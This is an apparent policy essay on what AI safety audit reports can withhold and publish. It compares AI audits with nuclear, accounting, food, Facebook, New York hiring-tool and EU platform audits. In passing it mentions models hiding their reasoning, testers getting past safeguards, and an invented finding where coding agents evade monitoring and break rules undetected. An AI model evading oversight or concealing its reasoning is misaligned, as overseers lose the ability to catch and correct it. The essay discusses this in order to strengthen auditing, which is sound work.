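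A legislature can avoid much of this by requiring the audit as well as its publication, as Illinois has done, although companies will still try to keep the scope narrow. For voluntary audits, the rule about citing assessments would let a company keep the results private as long as it did not advertise them. Some companies would choose to do so, and the public would then learn less about their systems but would not mistake a private favourable review for an open one.

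Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 suggests that companies will accept more publication than they first say. In October, the company reportedly sought strict control over what auditors published, then within two weeks gave up any veto over the findings of METR's embedded team. Weeks before the planned share sale, it also let METR report, in the separate assessment of Anthropic's research speed, that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold.

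These examples involve only one company and one well-known auditor, and Anthropic kept the right to redact in both arrangements. Anthropic may have accepted an unwelcome conclusion only because it could remove most of the evidence behind it. If so, a duty to publish conclusions would discourage far fewer audits than a duty to publish full reports.

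## Which information an audit report may withhold

A company that wants to keep part of an audit secret should be able to say who would be harmed if that part were published, and how. For example, a rival might copy a training method, or a criminal might exploit a security flaw. These risks may last only weeks or may be permanent. In most cases, the auditor can remove the harmful detail and still publish the conclusion.

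### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, adds that the information must actually be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it cannot readily find it by proper means. A developer's method for training a model fits this definition. Much of an audit report might too, since rivals would find it useful.

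Courts have used a narrower definition for FOIA, the federal records law. Since 1983, the D.C. Circuit has counted as a trade secret only a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its products. The Department of Justice's guide to the act gives the example of airbags, whose features and performance are not trade secrets because they describe the finished product and not how the company makes it. By the same reasoning, how often an AI model deceives its users would not be a trade secret, but the training that made it more honest could be.

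FOIA also exempts a much larger category, confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside sources. Under the leading test, which dated from 1974, information was confidential if releasing it would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected this test in a case brought by the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper that had asked how much individual grocery shops received in food-stamp payments, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the case. The justices ruled against the newspaper by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). They held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance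 of privacy.

An AI developer could probably meet that standard for nearly everything it tells a government tester, but withholding has two limits. Since 2016, agencies have had to identify a specific harm that release would foreseeably cause, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard*. Several courts have also held that information is not confidential if the agency told the supplier it would publish it. A government institute could therefore tell developers before testing which results it intends to release.

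The people who draft audit contracts have to choose between the same definitions of "confidential," even though FOIA does not govern private audits. If a contract defines the word as whatever the company keeps to itself, the company can withhold almost anything. Limiting it to information whose release would cause a particular harm requires the company to explain that harm.

### Trade secrets as property

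Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million producing health, safety and environmental data on its pesticides. It had to give the data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell the pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to show much of the data to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

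In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the justices agreed that trade secrets can be property under that amendment. The value of a trade secret lies in keeping others out, so publishing it destroys the owner's property. But whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on when the company had handed over the data:

- **Before October 1972**, Congress had made no promise to keep the data secret, so Monsanto had no claim.
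- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the law protected data that companies marked as trade secrets. Disclosing those data could be a taking, and the government might have to pay.
- **After September 1978**, Monsanto knew that the agency could publish the data and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides. It had no claim.

Even for the middle period, the Court did not stop the agency from disclosing data. Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

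Legislators who want audits published should therefore say so before the audits begin. A government that promised developers secrecy and then published their reports might have to compensate them. The comparison with Monsanto is imperfect, because Monsanto got permission to sell its pesticides in exchange for its data. American AI developers do not need a licence to sell their models, so they could argue that a law ordering them to publish gives them nothing in return.

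The 1978 pesticide law is also a useful model for deciding which parts of an audit report to publish. It made public the results of safety tests and information about a pesticide's effects on people and the environment. It generally kept manufacturing and quality-control processes secret, unless the EPA decided that disclosure was needed to protect against an unreasonable risk of injury. The trial judge had thought the EPA's approval of a product gave the public all the assurance it needed, but the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how much the public should see.

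### When a secret is also evidence of risk

Some facts about how a model is made are also evidence about its safety, and training methods are the clearest case. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned a new method could save a great deal of money. But training can also teach a model to hide its reasoning, which is why METR asked OpenAI about this when evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An auditor can report whether training encouraged this without explaining the rest of the training process.

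The amount of computing power used in training may show rivals how much a developer is investing and how soon to expect its next model. It is also an early indication of what a model might be able to do, and Illinois uses it to decide which developers need an audit. A public report can give a range or indicate whether a training run passed a threshold.

An auditor can usually publish a company's monitoring coverage (the share of AI agents' activity that its monitoring systems check) and withhold where the gaps are. Bucknall and colleagues point out that details of safeguards can be commercially sensitive because better safeguards make a model easier to deploy. But if an auditor finds that 40% of agents' activity goes unchecked, readers need to know this to judge the risk. An intruder or a misbehaving agent would benefit mainly from knowing which activity goes unchecked.

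Judges have disagreed about whether facts like these are commercial information. After Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests, an independent monitor reported on its efforts to obey the law, and *The New York Times* asked the government for the report. A federal judge in New York rejected the argument that everything about the company's compliance programme was commercial, according to the Department of Justice's summary of *N.Y. Times Co. v. DOJ* (2021). In 2022 she ordered the department to produce the report in line with her rulings, according to the department's later summary.

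An appeals court upheld the remaining redactions in 2024 without deciding what counted as commercial, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2024). The court relied instead on the exemption for the government's internal deliberations, partly to protect candour between officials and the monitor, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Mar. 14, 2024* (2024). The Chamber, a business lobby, had urged the court to treat confidential details of compliance programmes as commercial. In Washington, by contrast, the judge in the HSBC case found in 2021 that the bank monitor's report was commercial. An AI company seeking to withhold its monitoring coverage could therefore cite the HSBC case, while a requester could cite the other one.

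Most trade secrets in an audit will lose their value. If the cost of training halves about every eight months on average, as estimated, a method that halves a developer's cost would give it a lead of only about eight months over rivals improving at that rate. A redaction made to protect a trade secret could expire after a year or two unless the company showed that the information still gave it an advantage.

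Auditors can examine these secrets in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. They suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. A trade secret remains a trade secret if everyone who sees it has a duty to keep it confidential, so trade secrecy is a good reason to limit publication but a much weaker reason to refuse auditors access.

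### Security flaws and dangerous knowledge

Security redactions protect customers and the public more than the company. An attacker needs to know how to exploit a weakness, whereas most readers only need to know that it exists. For example, a hospital deciding whether to use a model would want to know that testers got past its safeguards in a day. The testers' transcripts would add little for the hospital but could help an attacker get past the safeguards faster.

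An opinion article in the Financial Express similarly argues that evaluators should not publish a "technical instruction manual for misuse," but that the public version of their report should keep their conclusion and the reasons for any redactions.

Even stating that a weakness exists can sometimes help an attacker, particularly if the statement names the faulty component. The auditor can then describe the problem more generally or delay publication. Software researchers have long used such delays. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, and they agree on a publication date, often about 90 days later, so that the maker can repair the flaw and customers can install the update first. Many researchers publish on the agreed date even if the repair is unfinished, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

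An auditor could handle a serious gap in a developer's monitoring in the same way, reporting soon that the gap exists and publishing more once it has checked the repair. But some AI weaknesses cannot be fully repaired. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. If the auditor had to wait for perfect safeguards, a company could postpone publication indefinitely. The general finding therefore needs a publication deadline that does not depend on the repair.

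A technique that works on one company's model may also work on others. If it does, a fix by the first company leaves the other companies exposed, and the auditor needs permission to warn them before publishing.

An auditor should permanently withhold knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, because no update to the model can make it safe to publish. The auditor can still report whether the model gave dangerous help, how much that help added to what people could find elsewhere, and whether the safeguards stopped it.

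### Why auditors keep their test questions secret

Auditors may also withhold their test questions. If a developer trains a model on these questions, the model may later answer them from memory, and its score will be a poor measure of how it handles new problems. The auditor then has to write another test, and anyone who relied on the score may have been misled. Some questions are also dangerous to release, such as those based on sensitive knowledge of cyberattacks.

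The auditor has to keep these test questions from the developer as well as the public. This is hard because outside evaluators commonly send their questions through the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't store such data, but Bucknall and colleagues consider it unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could check that a developer had honored it. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept another set entirely to themselves.

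A developer can also gain an unfair advantage by learning how a test works, even if it never sees the questions. Volkswagen's software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emissions controls at other times. An AI developer would rarely need such software, since it usually knows when someone is testing its model. If it also knew that an auditor would count only how many dangerous requests a filter caught, it could get a high score by making the filter block almost every request, including harmless ones.

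Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem," which arises when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may need to inspect a model's internals, which the developer wants to protect from theft. The developer may want to watch the evaluator to make sure it stays within the agreed limits, but by watching it could learn the questions. They discuss three possible solutions:

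- **A trusted intermediary** could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.
- **Cryptography** could help through zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Existing proposals protect the developer's model but let the developer see the whole audit. The researchers knew of no work on proving that a developer was not recording an evaluator's questions.
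- **Special hardware** could run the test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip. An early demonstration worked only for standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

None of these was ready for a full audit in 2025. Until one is, auditors have to rely on contracts, new questions and a reserve of questions they never send to a developer's servers.

Secrecy can also hide a badly designed test. Bucknall and colleagues find the case for public scrutiny of evaluators compelling, and suggest accrediting evaluators and being more open about tests in less sensitive fields. Withholding an evaluator's methods from the developer can make an audit less thorough. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

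A public report can avoid much of the problem with publishing test questions by describing the subject of the test, the number of questions, the scoring and the results, and including a few questions that the auditor no longer uses. When the auditor retires the test, it can publish the remaining questions, except any dangerous ones. The report should also identify the version of the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using an arbitrary code, which reveals nothing about the model's design but lets readers check whether two tests examined the same version.

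### Employees' names

Publishing an employee's name can expose them to harassment or make it harder for them to find another job. This harm has no obvious end date and is separate from any harm to the company's business. In the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, personnel, medical and similar files come under a different exemption from trade secrets. One court observed in 2001 that the names of a private foundation's employees might not be commercial information on their own.

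Auditors can usually replace an employee's name with a job title, such as "an engineer." If only three engineers worked on the system, auditors may also have to leave out the team and the date. These omissions mainly protect the employee from outsiders.

Senior executives have less claim to anonymity for their official decisions, much like the Hungarian defence lawyers for their professional appointments. If a chief executive overruled a warning, the job title is part of the finding. The auditors' names should normally stay in the report so that readers can check for conflicts of interest.

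### Information that could move a share price

An audit could affect the value of a company's shares. For example, a finding that a model is unsafe might delay its launch and reduce the company's expected revenue. Anyone who read the report early could trade on it at other investors' expense.

If an audit report could affect the company's share price, it should be released to everyone at once, and people who have already read it should be barred from trading until then. This may justify delaying the report by hours or days, or a little longer if the company is about to make an announcement, but not keeping it secret permanently. Disclosing a serious safety problem is not unfair to investors who sell in response, and those who bought shares without being told about it have a better complaint.

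A company can have a strong reason to withhold details such as an unannounced launch date, which would help competitors plan. Readers rarely need the date to understand a safety finding, and the auditor can add it to the report after the company announces it.

### Why embarrassment is not a ground

Almost any critical finding could embarrass a company, so allowing redactions to prevent embarrassment would let the company remove the findings readers most need and keep the favorable ones.

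The U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote to its Monsanto decision that if published data revealed a pesticide's harmful side effects and Monsanto lost sales, the loss would not count as the taking of a trade secret. Sales would have fallen because customers valued the product less, not because a competitor had gained Monsanto's knowledge. FOIA decisions are similar. In a 2013 case described in the Department of Justice's guide, a judge accepted that news of an investigation might embarrass a company or damage its reputation, but held that this did not make the information commercial.

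Bucknall and colleagues suggest that some developers may also keep their training data private partly to defend themselves against copyright claims. Avoiding a lawsuit is different from protecting an advantage over competitors.

The company's best argument is that an inaccurate report can do unfair damage, since customers might abandon a safe product. The company should therefore be able to correct factual errors before publication and publish a reply. The Financial Express article would let the company submit corrections and additional evidence, but argues that a dispute over wording should not keep a finding from being published.

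A passage may be embarrassing and also contain a real secret. It helps to check whether the company publishes similar information when it is favourable. Anthropic's system cards, for example, have included estimates of how much its AI progress has accelerated, so the company would struggle to argue that every such estimate is a trade secret.

### An invented finding in six sentences

Suppose an auditor sends a developer the six-sentence finding in the first column below. The company, the people and the events are invented.

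| Full report | What a ground for secrecy removes | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For two weeks in March, the company monitored only 61% of its internal coding agents' actions, and none on its testing servers, although its safety framework promised 95%. | Security: which servers had no monitoring | For two weeks in March, the company monitored only 61% of its internal coding agents' actions, although its safety framework promised 95%. |
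| 2. Agents could also avoid the remaining monitoring by the method described in Appendix A. | Security: the method | Agents could also avoid the remaining monitoring. |
| 3. The company had switched off part of the monitoring to free computing power for a new training method, described in Appendix B, that cut its costs by 30%. | Trade secrets: the training method and the saving | The company had switched off part of the monitoring to free computing power for training. |
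| 4. Dana Reed, an engineer, warned the head of research, who left the monitoring off. | Privacy: the engineer's name | An employee warned the head of research, who left the monitoring off. |
| 5. In a test of 200 tasks, reproduced in Appendix C, agents broke the company's rules 18 times, and the monitoring missed 11 of these cases. | The auditor's secrets: the tasks | In a test of 200 unpublished tasks, agents broke the company's rules 18 times, and the monitoring missed 11 of these cases. |
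| 6. The company did not follow its safety framework, and repairs will probably delay the model it plans to launch on 9 June. | Share price: the launch date and the delay, until the company announces them to all investors | The company did not follow its safety framework. |

The company would probably dislike the third and fourth sentences most, but embarrassment is not a reason to withhold anything. The company might argue that the third sentence reveals a shortage of computing power. Rivals could learn a little from that, but without the sentence readers would lose the explanation for the gap and the best evidence of how managers weighed safety against speed.

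The fourth sentence needs more care because "an employee" would not hide Reed's identity from colleagues if she was the only person who could have known about the problem. The auditor could instead write that the head of research knew about the gap and left the monitoring off, which protects Reed better and keeps the important fact.

The auditor could publish much of the withheld material later. After checking the repairs, it could name the servers and describe in general terms how agents had avoided the monitoring. It could release the 200 tasks after retiring the test, and the training method once rivals had caught up. It would leave out Reed's name unless she agreed to be named.

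## What other industries learned from secret and published audits

People may tell an auditor less if they expect what they say to be published. Companies and governments use this argument to keep whole reports secret, not only the names and technical details that could do harm. The US government argued that publishing the HSBC monitor's report would make him less effective, and an appeals court upheld redactions to the Volkswagen monitor's report partly to protect candour. If the argument is right, publication could make people less safe, because auditors would find out less.

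When an audit is confidential, employees may speak more freely, auditors may write more bluntly, and managers may spend their time fixing a problem instead of defending the company's reputation. But these benefits may not require a secret report, because an auditor can keep its interview notes private and still publish its conclusions. The lessons from other industries therefore depend on what they kept secret and from whom.

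### Private reviews of nuclear plants

The best case for confidentiality comes from American nuclear power. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it.

A team of INPO staff and experienced engineers from other companies visits each plant about every two years. They watch operators at work, read records and interview staff. They then compare what they find with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. The plant's managers receive the findings, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public does not see the report or the grade.

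Other nuclear companies do hear about the results. According to Claims Journal (2010), chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants have to answer for them. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but less clear about two of its coal-fired ones.

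Insurance adds a financial penalty. Plant owners buy property cover from an insurer they jointly own, which considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance will pay. Each company therefore has a direct interest in how well the others run their reactors.

American nuclear plants had far fewer unplanned emergency shutdowns in 2000 than in 1980, which is consistent with INPO having made them safer. But every operator joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare them with. Over the same period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO's reviews caused, let alone how much was due to their confidentiality.

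The NRC also stations its own inspectors at every plant, publishes their reports, and can fine owners or shut reactors down. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left. Private criticism seems to have worked much better once a public regulator had acted.

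Even two sets of inspectors can miss a serious problem. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed that leaking acid was eating a large hole in the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The damage went on for several years before workers discovered it in 2002.

After the 2010 oil spill, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its *Safety is not proprietary* called for more effective government oversight and a change in the industry's own safety culture. Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary of the commission's findings for the British rail industry, stresses that self-policing was meant to supplement government regulation.

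INPO's secrecy also meant that the public could miss safety warnings. In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that about 12 times in two years the NRC had not issued its own notice about a potential safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's were not public, so people living near the plants might not have learned of these problems.

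### Why the court protected INPO's reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for safety reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had given the agency. The NRC refused. In a letter denying a request for INPO reports, the NRC argued that INPO supplied them voluntarily and in confidence, and that releasing any of them would make such information harder to get in future.

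A trial judge accepted the NRC's argument in 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but an appeals panel sent the case back. The judge ruled for the NRC again, this time reasoning that disclosure would create "antagonism" and make the agency less effective. A panel overturned that ruling too, according to the department's *Significant New Decisions* (1991).

The full appeals court then reheard the case and sided with the NRC. Under the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), commercial information that a company voluntarily gives the government is exempt from FOIA if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The majority reasoned that companies would volunteer less if they could not count on confidentiality. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), an environmental law publisher's summary, notes that INPO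 compiled the reports from candid comments by plant employees. In March 1993, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993).

This ruling supports the candour argument less than it first appears to, because the court protected INPO's reports without testing whether INPO needed the protection. Under the court's rule, a judge has to ask what the company customarily keeps private, but does not have to decide whether publication would silence anyone. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in dissent that judges would no longer have an objective way to check claims of confidentiality.

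### A year to fix problems in private

Inspections of American accounting firms combine confidentiality with a deadline. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect firms that audit listed companies. Part I of an inspection report, which covers faults in particular audits, is public. Part II covers weaknesses in quality control, which is how the firm supervises and checks its own work.

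The PCAOB's *Remediation* page explains that Part II of an inspection report, which contains criticisms of a firm's quality control, is private when the board first issues the report. The firm has 12 months to address the criticisms and shows the board what it has done. If the board is not satisfied, the firm can ask the SEC, which oversees the board, to review the decision. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* says that the board then publishes the relevant criticisms unless the firm asks for a review and the SEC objects. Publication means that the firm made too little effort or progress on those criticisms during the 12 months, not that the board has judged the whole firm.

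This gives a firm a reason to fix its problems quickly and some reason to be frank with inspectors. But outsiders never learn what it fixed in time, and they may wait years to learn what it did not. Thomson Reuters reported that on 3 February 2025 the board published criticisms of Deloitte's quality control from its 2021 inspections. The board had now found problems with parts of the quality control at both Deloitte and Grant Thornton four times in a row. The threat of publication evidently did not get these two firms to fix everything, though it may have led them to fix easier problems that stayed private.

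Investors also have trouble interpreting good inspection results. In September 2026 the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* described astonishing improvements in the results of the four largest firms, whose clients make up about 80% of the value of listed companies. The firms might have become much better, or a deregulatory SEC might have weakened the board. Because the board's internal processes are not public, the article could only speculate about the cause.

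The board chose some of this secrecy itself. According to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, the law left the form and content of the public reports mostly to the board, which decided in its early years not to name the listed companies whose audits were deficient. It later added a section on further types of deficiency. A regulator can therefore gradually publish more without a new law.

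AI auditors could adopt the deadline, but 12 months would be too long. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra that October. A criticism of how the company tested Sol, if published a year later, would concern a model that many customers had stopped using. A deadline of a few weeks, or the next major release if sooner, would work better. Even with this shorter deadline, auditors should delay publishing only the details of a serious gap.

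### Advice and certification for imported food

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets accredited private auditors conduct two kinds of audit of foreign food producers. A consultative audit is for the producer's internal use, to help it prepare for a regulatory audit. Only the results of a regulatory audit can support a certificate, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

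The two reports also have different readers. eCFR's *What must an accredited third-party certification body include in food safety audit reports* requires auditors to give the producer a consultative report within 45 days. Auditors send regulatory reports to the FDA, but the agency can demand a consultative report only under its power to inspect food records, which it generally has when it reasonably believes a food could cause serious harm. Auditors must keep records of both kinds of audit for four years, and if they find a serious risk to public health during either, they must notify the FDA immediately.

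This is close to the rule suggested earlier for AI audits, under which a company would decide before the work began whether it might later cite the results. A producer can ask for blunt advice without publishing it, but it cannot show customers a favourable consultative report as though it were a certificate. The duty to warn the FDA also prevents the producer from hiding a danger by calling the audit "consultative".

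The food rules show how to write such a distinction into law, but they are not evidence that producers tell consultative auditors more or that food is safer as a result. The public also does not automatically receive the regulatory reports. An AI version would need a workable definition of a serious risk, which is hard to write. For example, the attack on Hugging Face did not count as a reportable incident under California's law.

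### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over its handling of users' privacy. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years. PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, carried out the assessments, and the FTC received the reports.

In its 2017 assessment, which covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018). But in 2015 Facebook had learned that the developer of a personality app had sold users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, according to Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018).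 The estimated number of people affected later rose to 87 million.

In March 2018, after the press exposed the leak, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, requested the 2013, 2015 and 2017 assessments under FOIA. In April, it received a redacted copy of the 2017 assessment (EPIC, 2018). It was still unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook Audit For FTC Finds No Issues Despite Cambridge Analytica Scandal*.

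PwC checked Facebook's privacy programme against a description that Facebook had written. A letter to the FTC, which EPIC (2018) later obtained, describes the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC (2018) included management's assertion in its report. An assessor could find all 61 controls working and still miss a harm that none of them was designed to prevent. Illinois's AI audits could have the same weakness, since they will check whether a developer followed a safety framework it wrote itself.

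FTC staff had noticed problems before the scandal. In emails released to EPIC (2018), they complained that the 2015 assessment did not show whether or how Facebook had addressed the privacy effects of its acquisitions, and they raised similar concerns about the 2017 assessment. According to the letter sent in reply, the formal controls covered newly acquired companies to the extent that Facebook had built their technology into its consumer products, and PwC had access to the relevant documentation. Outside experts could have joined this argument years earlier if they had known about it.

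Secrecy does not explain the whole failure. PwC's conclusion would still have been wrong if everyone had read it in 2017, and publication might only have misled more people. But the case is evidence against a broad version of the candour argument. Facebook could expect the public not to read the full assessment, yet PwC's report did not mention the leak. If Facebook kept quiet about the leak, fear of the FTC could explain its silence at least as well as fear of the public, because the FTC was going to read the report and could punish the company.

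Facebook settled with the FTC again in 2019 and agreed to pay $5 billion. The new order required assessors to gather and test their own evidence rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. That requirement addressed PwC's methods, which were probably a more important cause of the failure than who could read its assessments.

### New York employers with no audit to read

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent audit every year and post the results online if they use certain automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor measures how the tool treats people of different races and sexes. Employers must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

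The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and online profiles of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

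These figures do not mean that more than 370 employers broke the law. Some may not have used a relevant tool, and others may have posted reports where the students could not find them. The law also leaves employers to judge whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply, so two employers could use the same software and reach opposite conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a report "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer owed one.

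The reports that employers published looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then did not post the audit. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

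Employers had a reason to publish only favorable audits. Someone suing for discrimination could use a bad ratio as evidence, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues consider selective publication consistent with their findings but could not prove it. They also could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, because they had no reliable figures for all the tools in use or for how those tools behaved before the law.

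The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later put some of the blame on enforcement. In December 2025 he published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. He called the department's system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. It also had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one.

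The department may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC, though this prediction is about the department's work in general.

New York's experience shows the risk of letting companies decide whether an audit requirement applies to them. Illinois avoids much of this risk by using revenue and computing power as its thresholds, and the few developers above them are well known. Outsiders will still find it hard to tell whether an auditor examined every important system inside such a company, because they may not know that a system exists. New York has no central collection of audits. A public register listing who commissioned each audit and when it began would make a missing report easier to notice.

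### Europe's published audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a study of the law's effect on advertising, notes that a company whose audit is not positive must act on the auditor's recommendations. The company pays for the audit and chooses the auditor.

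Companies must publish the report within three months of receiving it. They can remove confidential information, or details that would make the service insecure, undermine public security or harm users. But they must send the complete report to the European Commission and the responsible national regulator, with their reasons for each removal. Officials can therefore check the redactions, whereas Illinois does not guarantee them a way to do so.

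Because the reports are public, researchers could compare them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) covers the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in total. It examines how the auditors checked three duties: giving users control over recommendations, not profiling children for advertising, and not targeting adverts with sensitive personal data.

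The auditors interpreted the same duties very differently. EY claimed to have validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube told children from adults, but gave no accuracy figure and did not explain its method. For Facebook, EY accepted relying on the age users gave. Its reports on Facebook and Instagram used almost identical methods and reached the same conclusions, although the two platforms have different users.

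KPMG was more open about the limits of its TikTok audit. It wrote that it had not obtained enough evidence to determine whether users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the audit period, and it gave TikTok a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who admitted limits reached negative conclusions, while positive conclusions came with unsupported claims.

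This pattern comes from only four reports and two accounting firms, so it could reflect a difference between EY and KPMG rather than a general rule. If it holds more widely, publication could also discourage candour, because a platform would have a reason to prefer an auditor that expressed fewer doubts. To avoid this, auditors need a way to report publicly that they could not reach a conclusion, separately from a finding that the company failed.

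Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing methods. The researchers also could not check whether the auditors had done everything they described. They cite earlier research that found large differences in how auditors chose samples and how much they relied on the platforms' own data. Sampling is difficult on services this large, and the 2025 paper *Doing Audits Right* is about how it should work in DSA audits and risk assessments.

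None of this shows whether the audits made the platforms safer, but publication let outsiders see within about a year that some of the evidence was thin. The public could scrutinize Facebook's earlier assessments only after a scandal.

### How much of this applies to AI

The table compares the conditions under which these audits took place with those facing AI auditors.

| Field | Who does the examination | What they measure against | Who else can check |
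|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | INPO, for every operator | INPO's own standards, refined since 1979 | NRC inspectors at every plant |
| US accounting firms | The PCAOB | Written auditing standards | The SEC |
| Imported food | Accredited private auditors | Food-safety law and industry standards | The FDA |
| Facebook, 2013–2017 | PwC | Controls that Facebook described | FTC staff |
| New York hiring tools | Auditors hired by employers | A fixed ratio with no minimum | A city agency that relied on complaints |
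| Large EU platforms | Auditors hired by the platforms | Legal duties with some undefined terms | The European Commission and national regulators |
| Frontier AI in the US, late 2026 | A few dozen organisations; the developer usually chooses | Mostly the developer's own safety framework | Government testers, by agreement with the developer |

Reviews of AI companies are sometimes as secret as INPO's, but they lack the arrangements that made INPO's secrecy tolerable. No American regulator has inspectors at every AI company who can shut a model down. Developers do not have to explain poor grades to their rivals in person, and METR wrote its report on four companies in a way that avoided comparing them. Insurers do not yet appear to use the results. A confidential review under these conditions depends almost entirely on the goodwill of the company that commissioned it.

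The AI industry might be able to build some of this. It has few enough companies that their chief executives could meet regularly to discuss audits, and a disaster at one developer could bring restrictions on all of them. But nuclear operators lose little by helping one another because they mostly do not compete for the same customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do, and each would worry that the other might learn how it trains its models.

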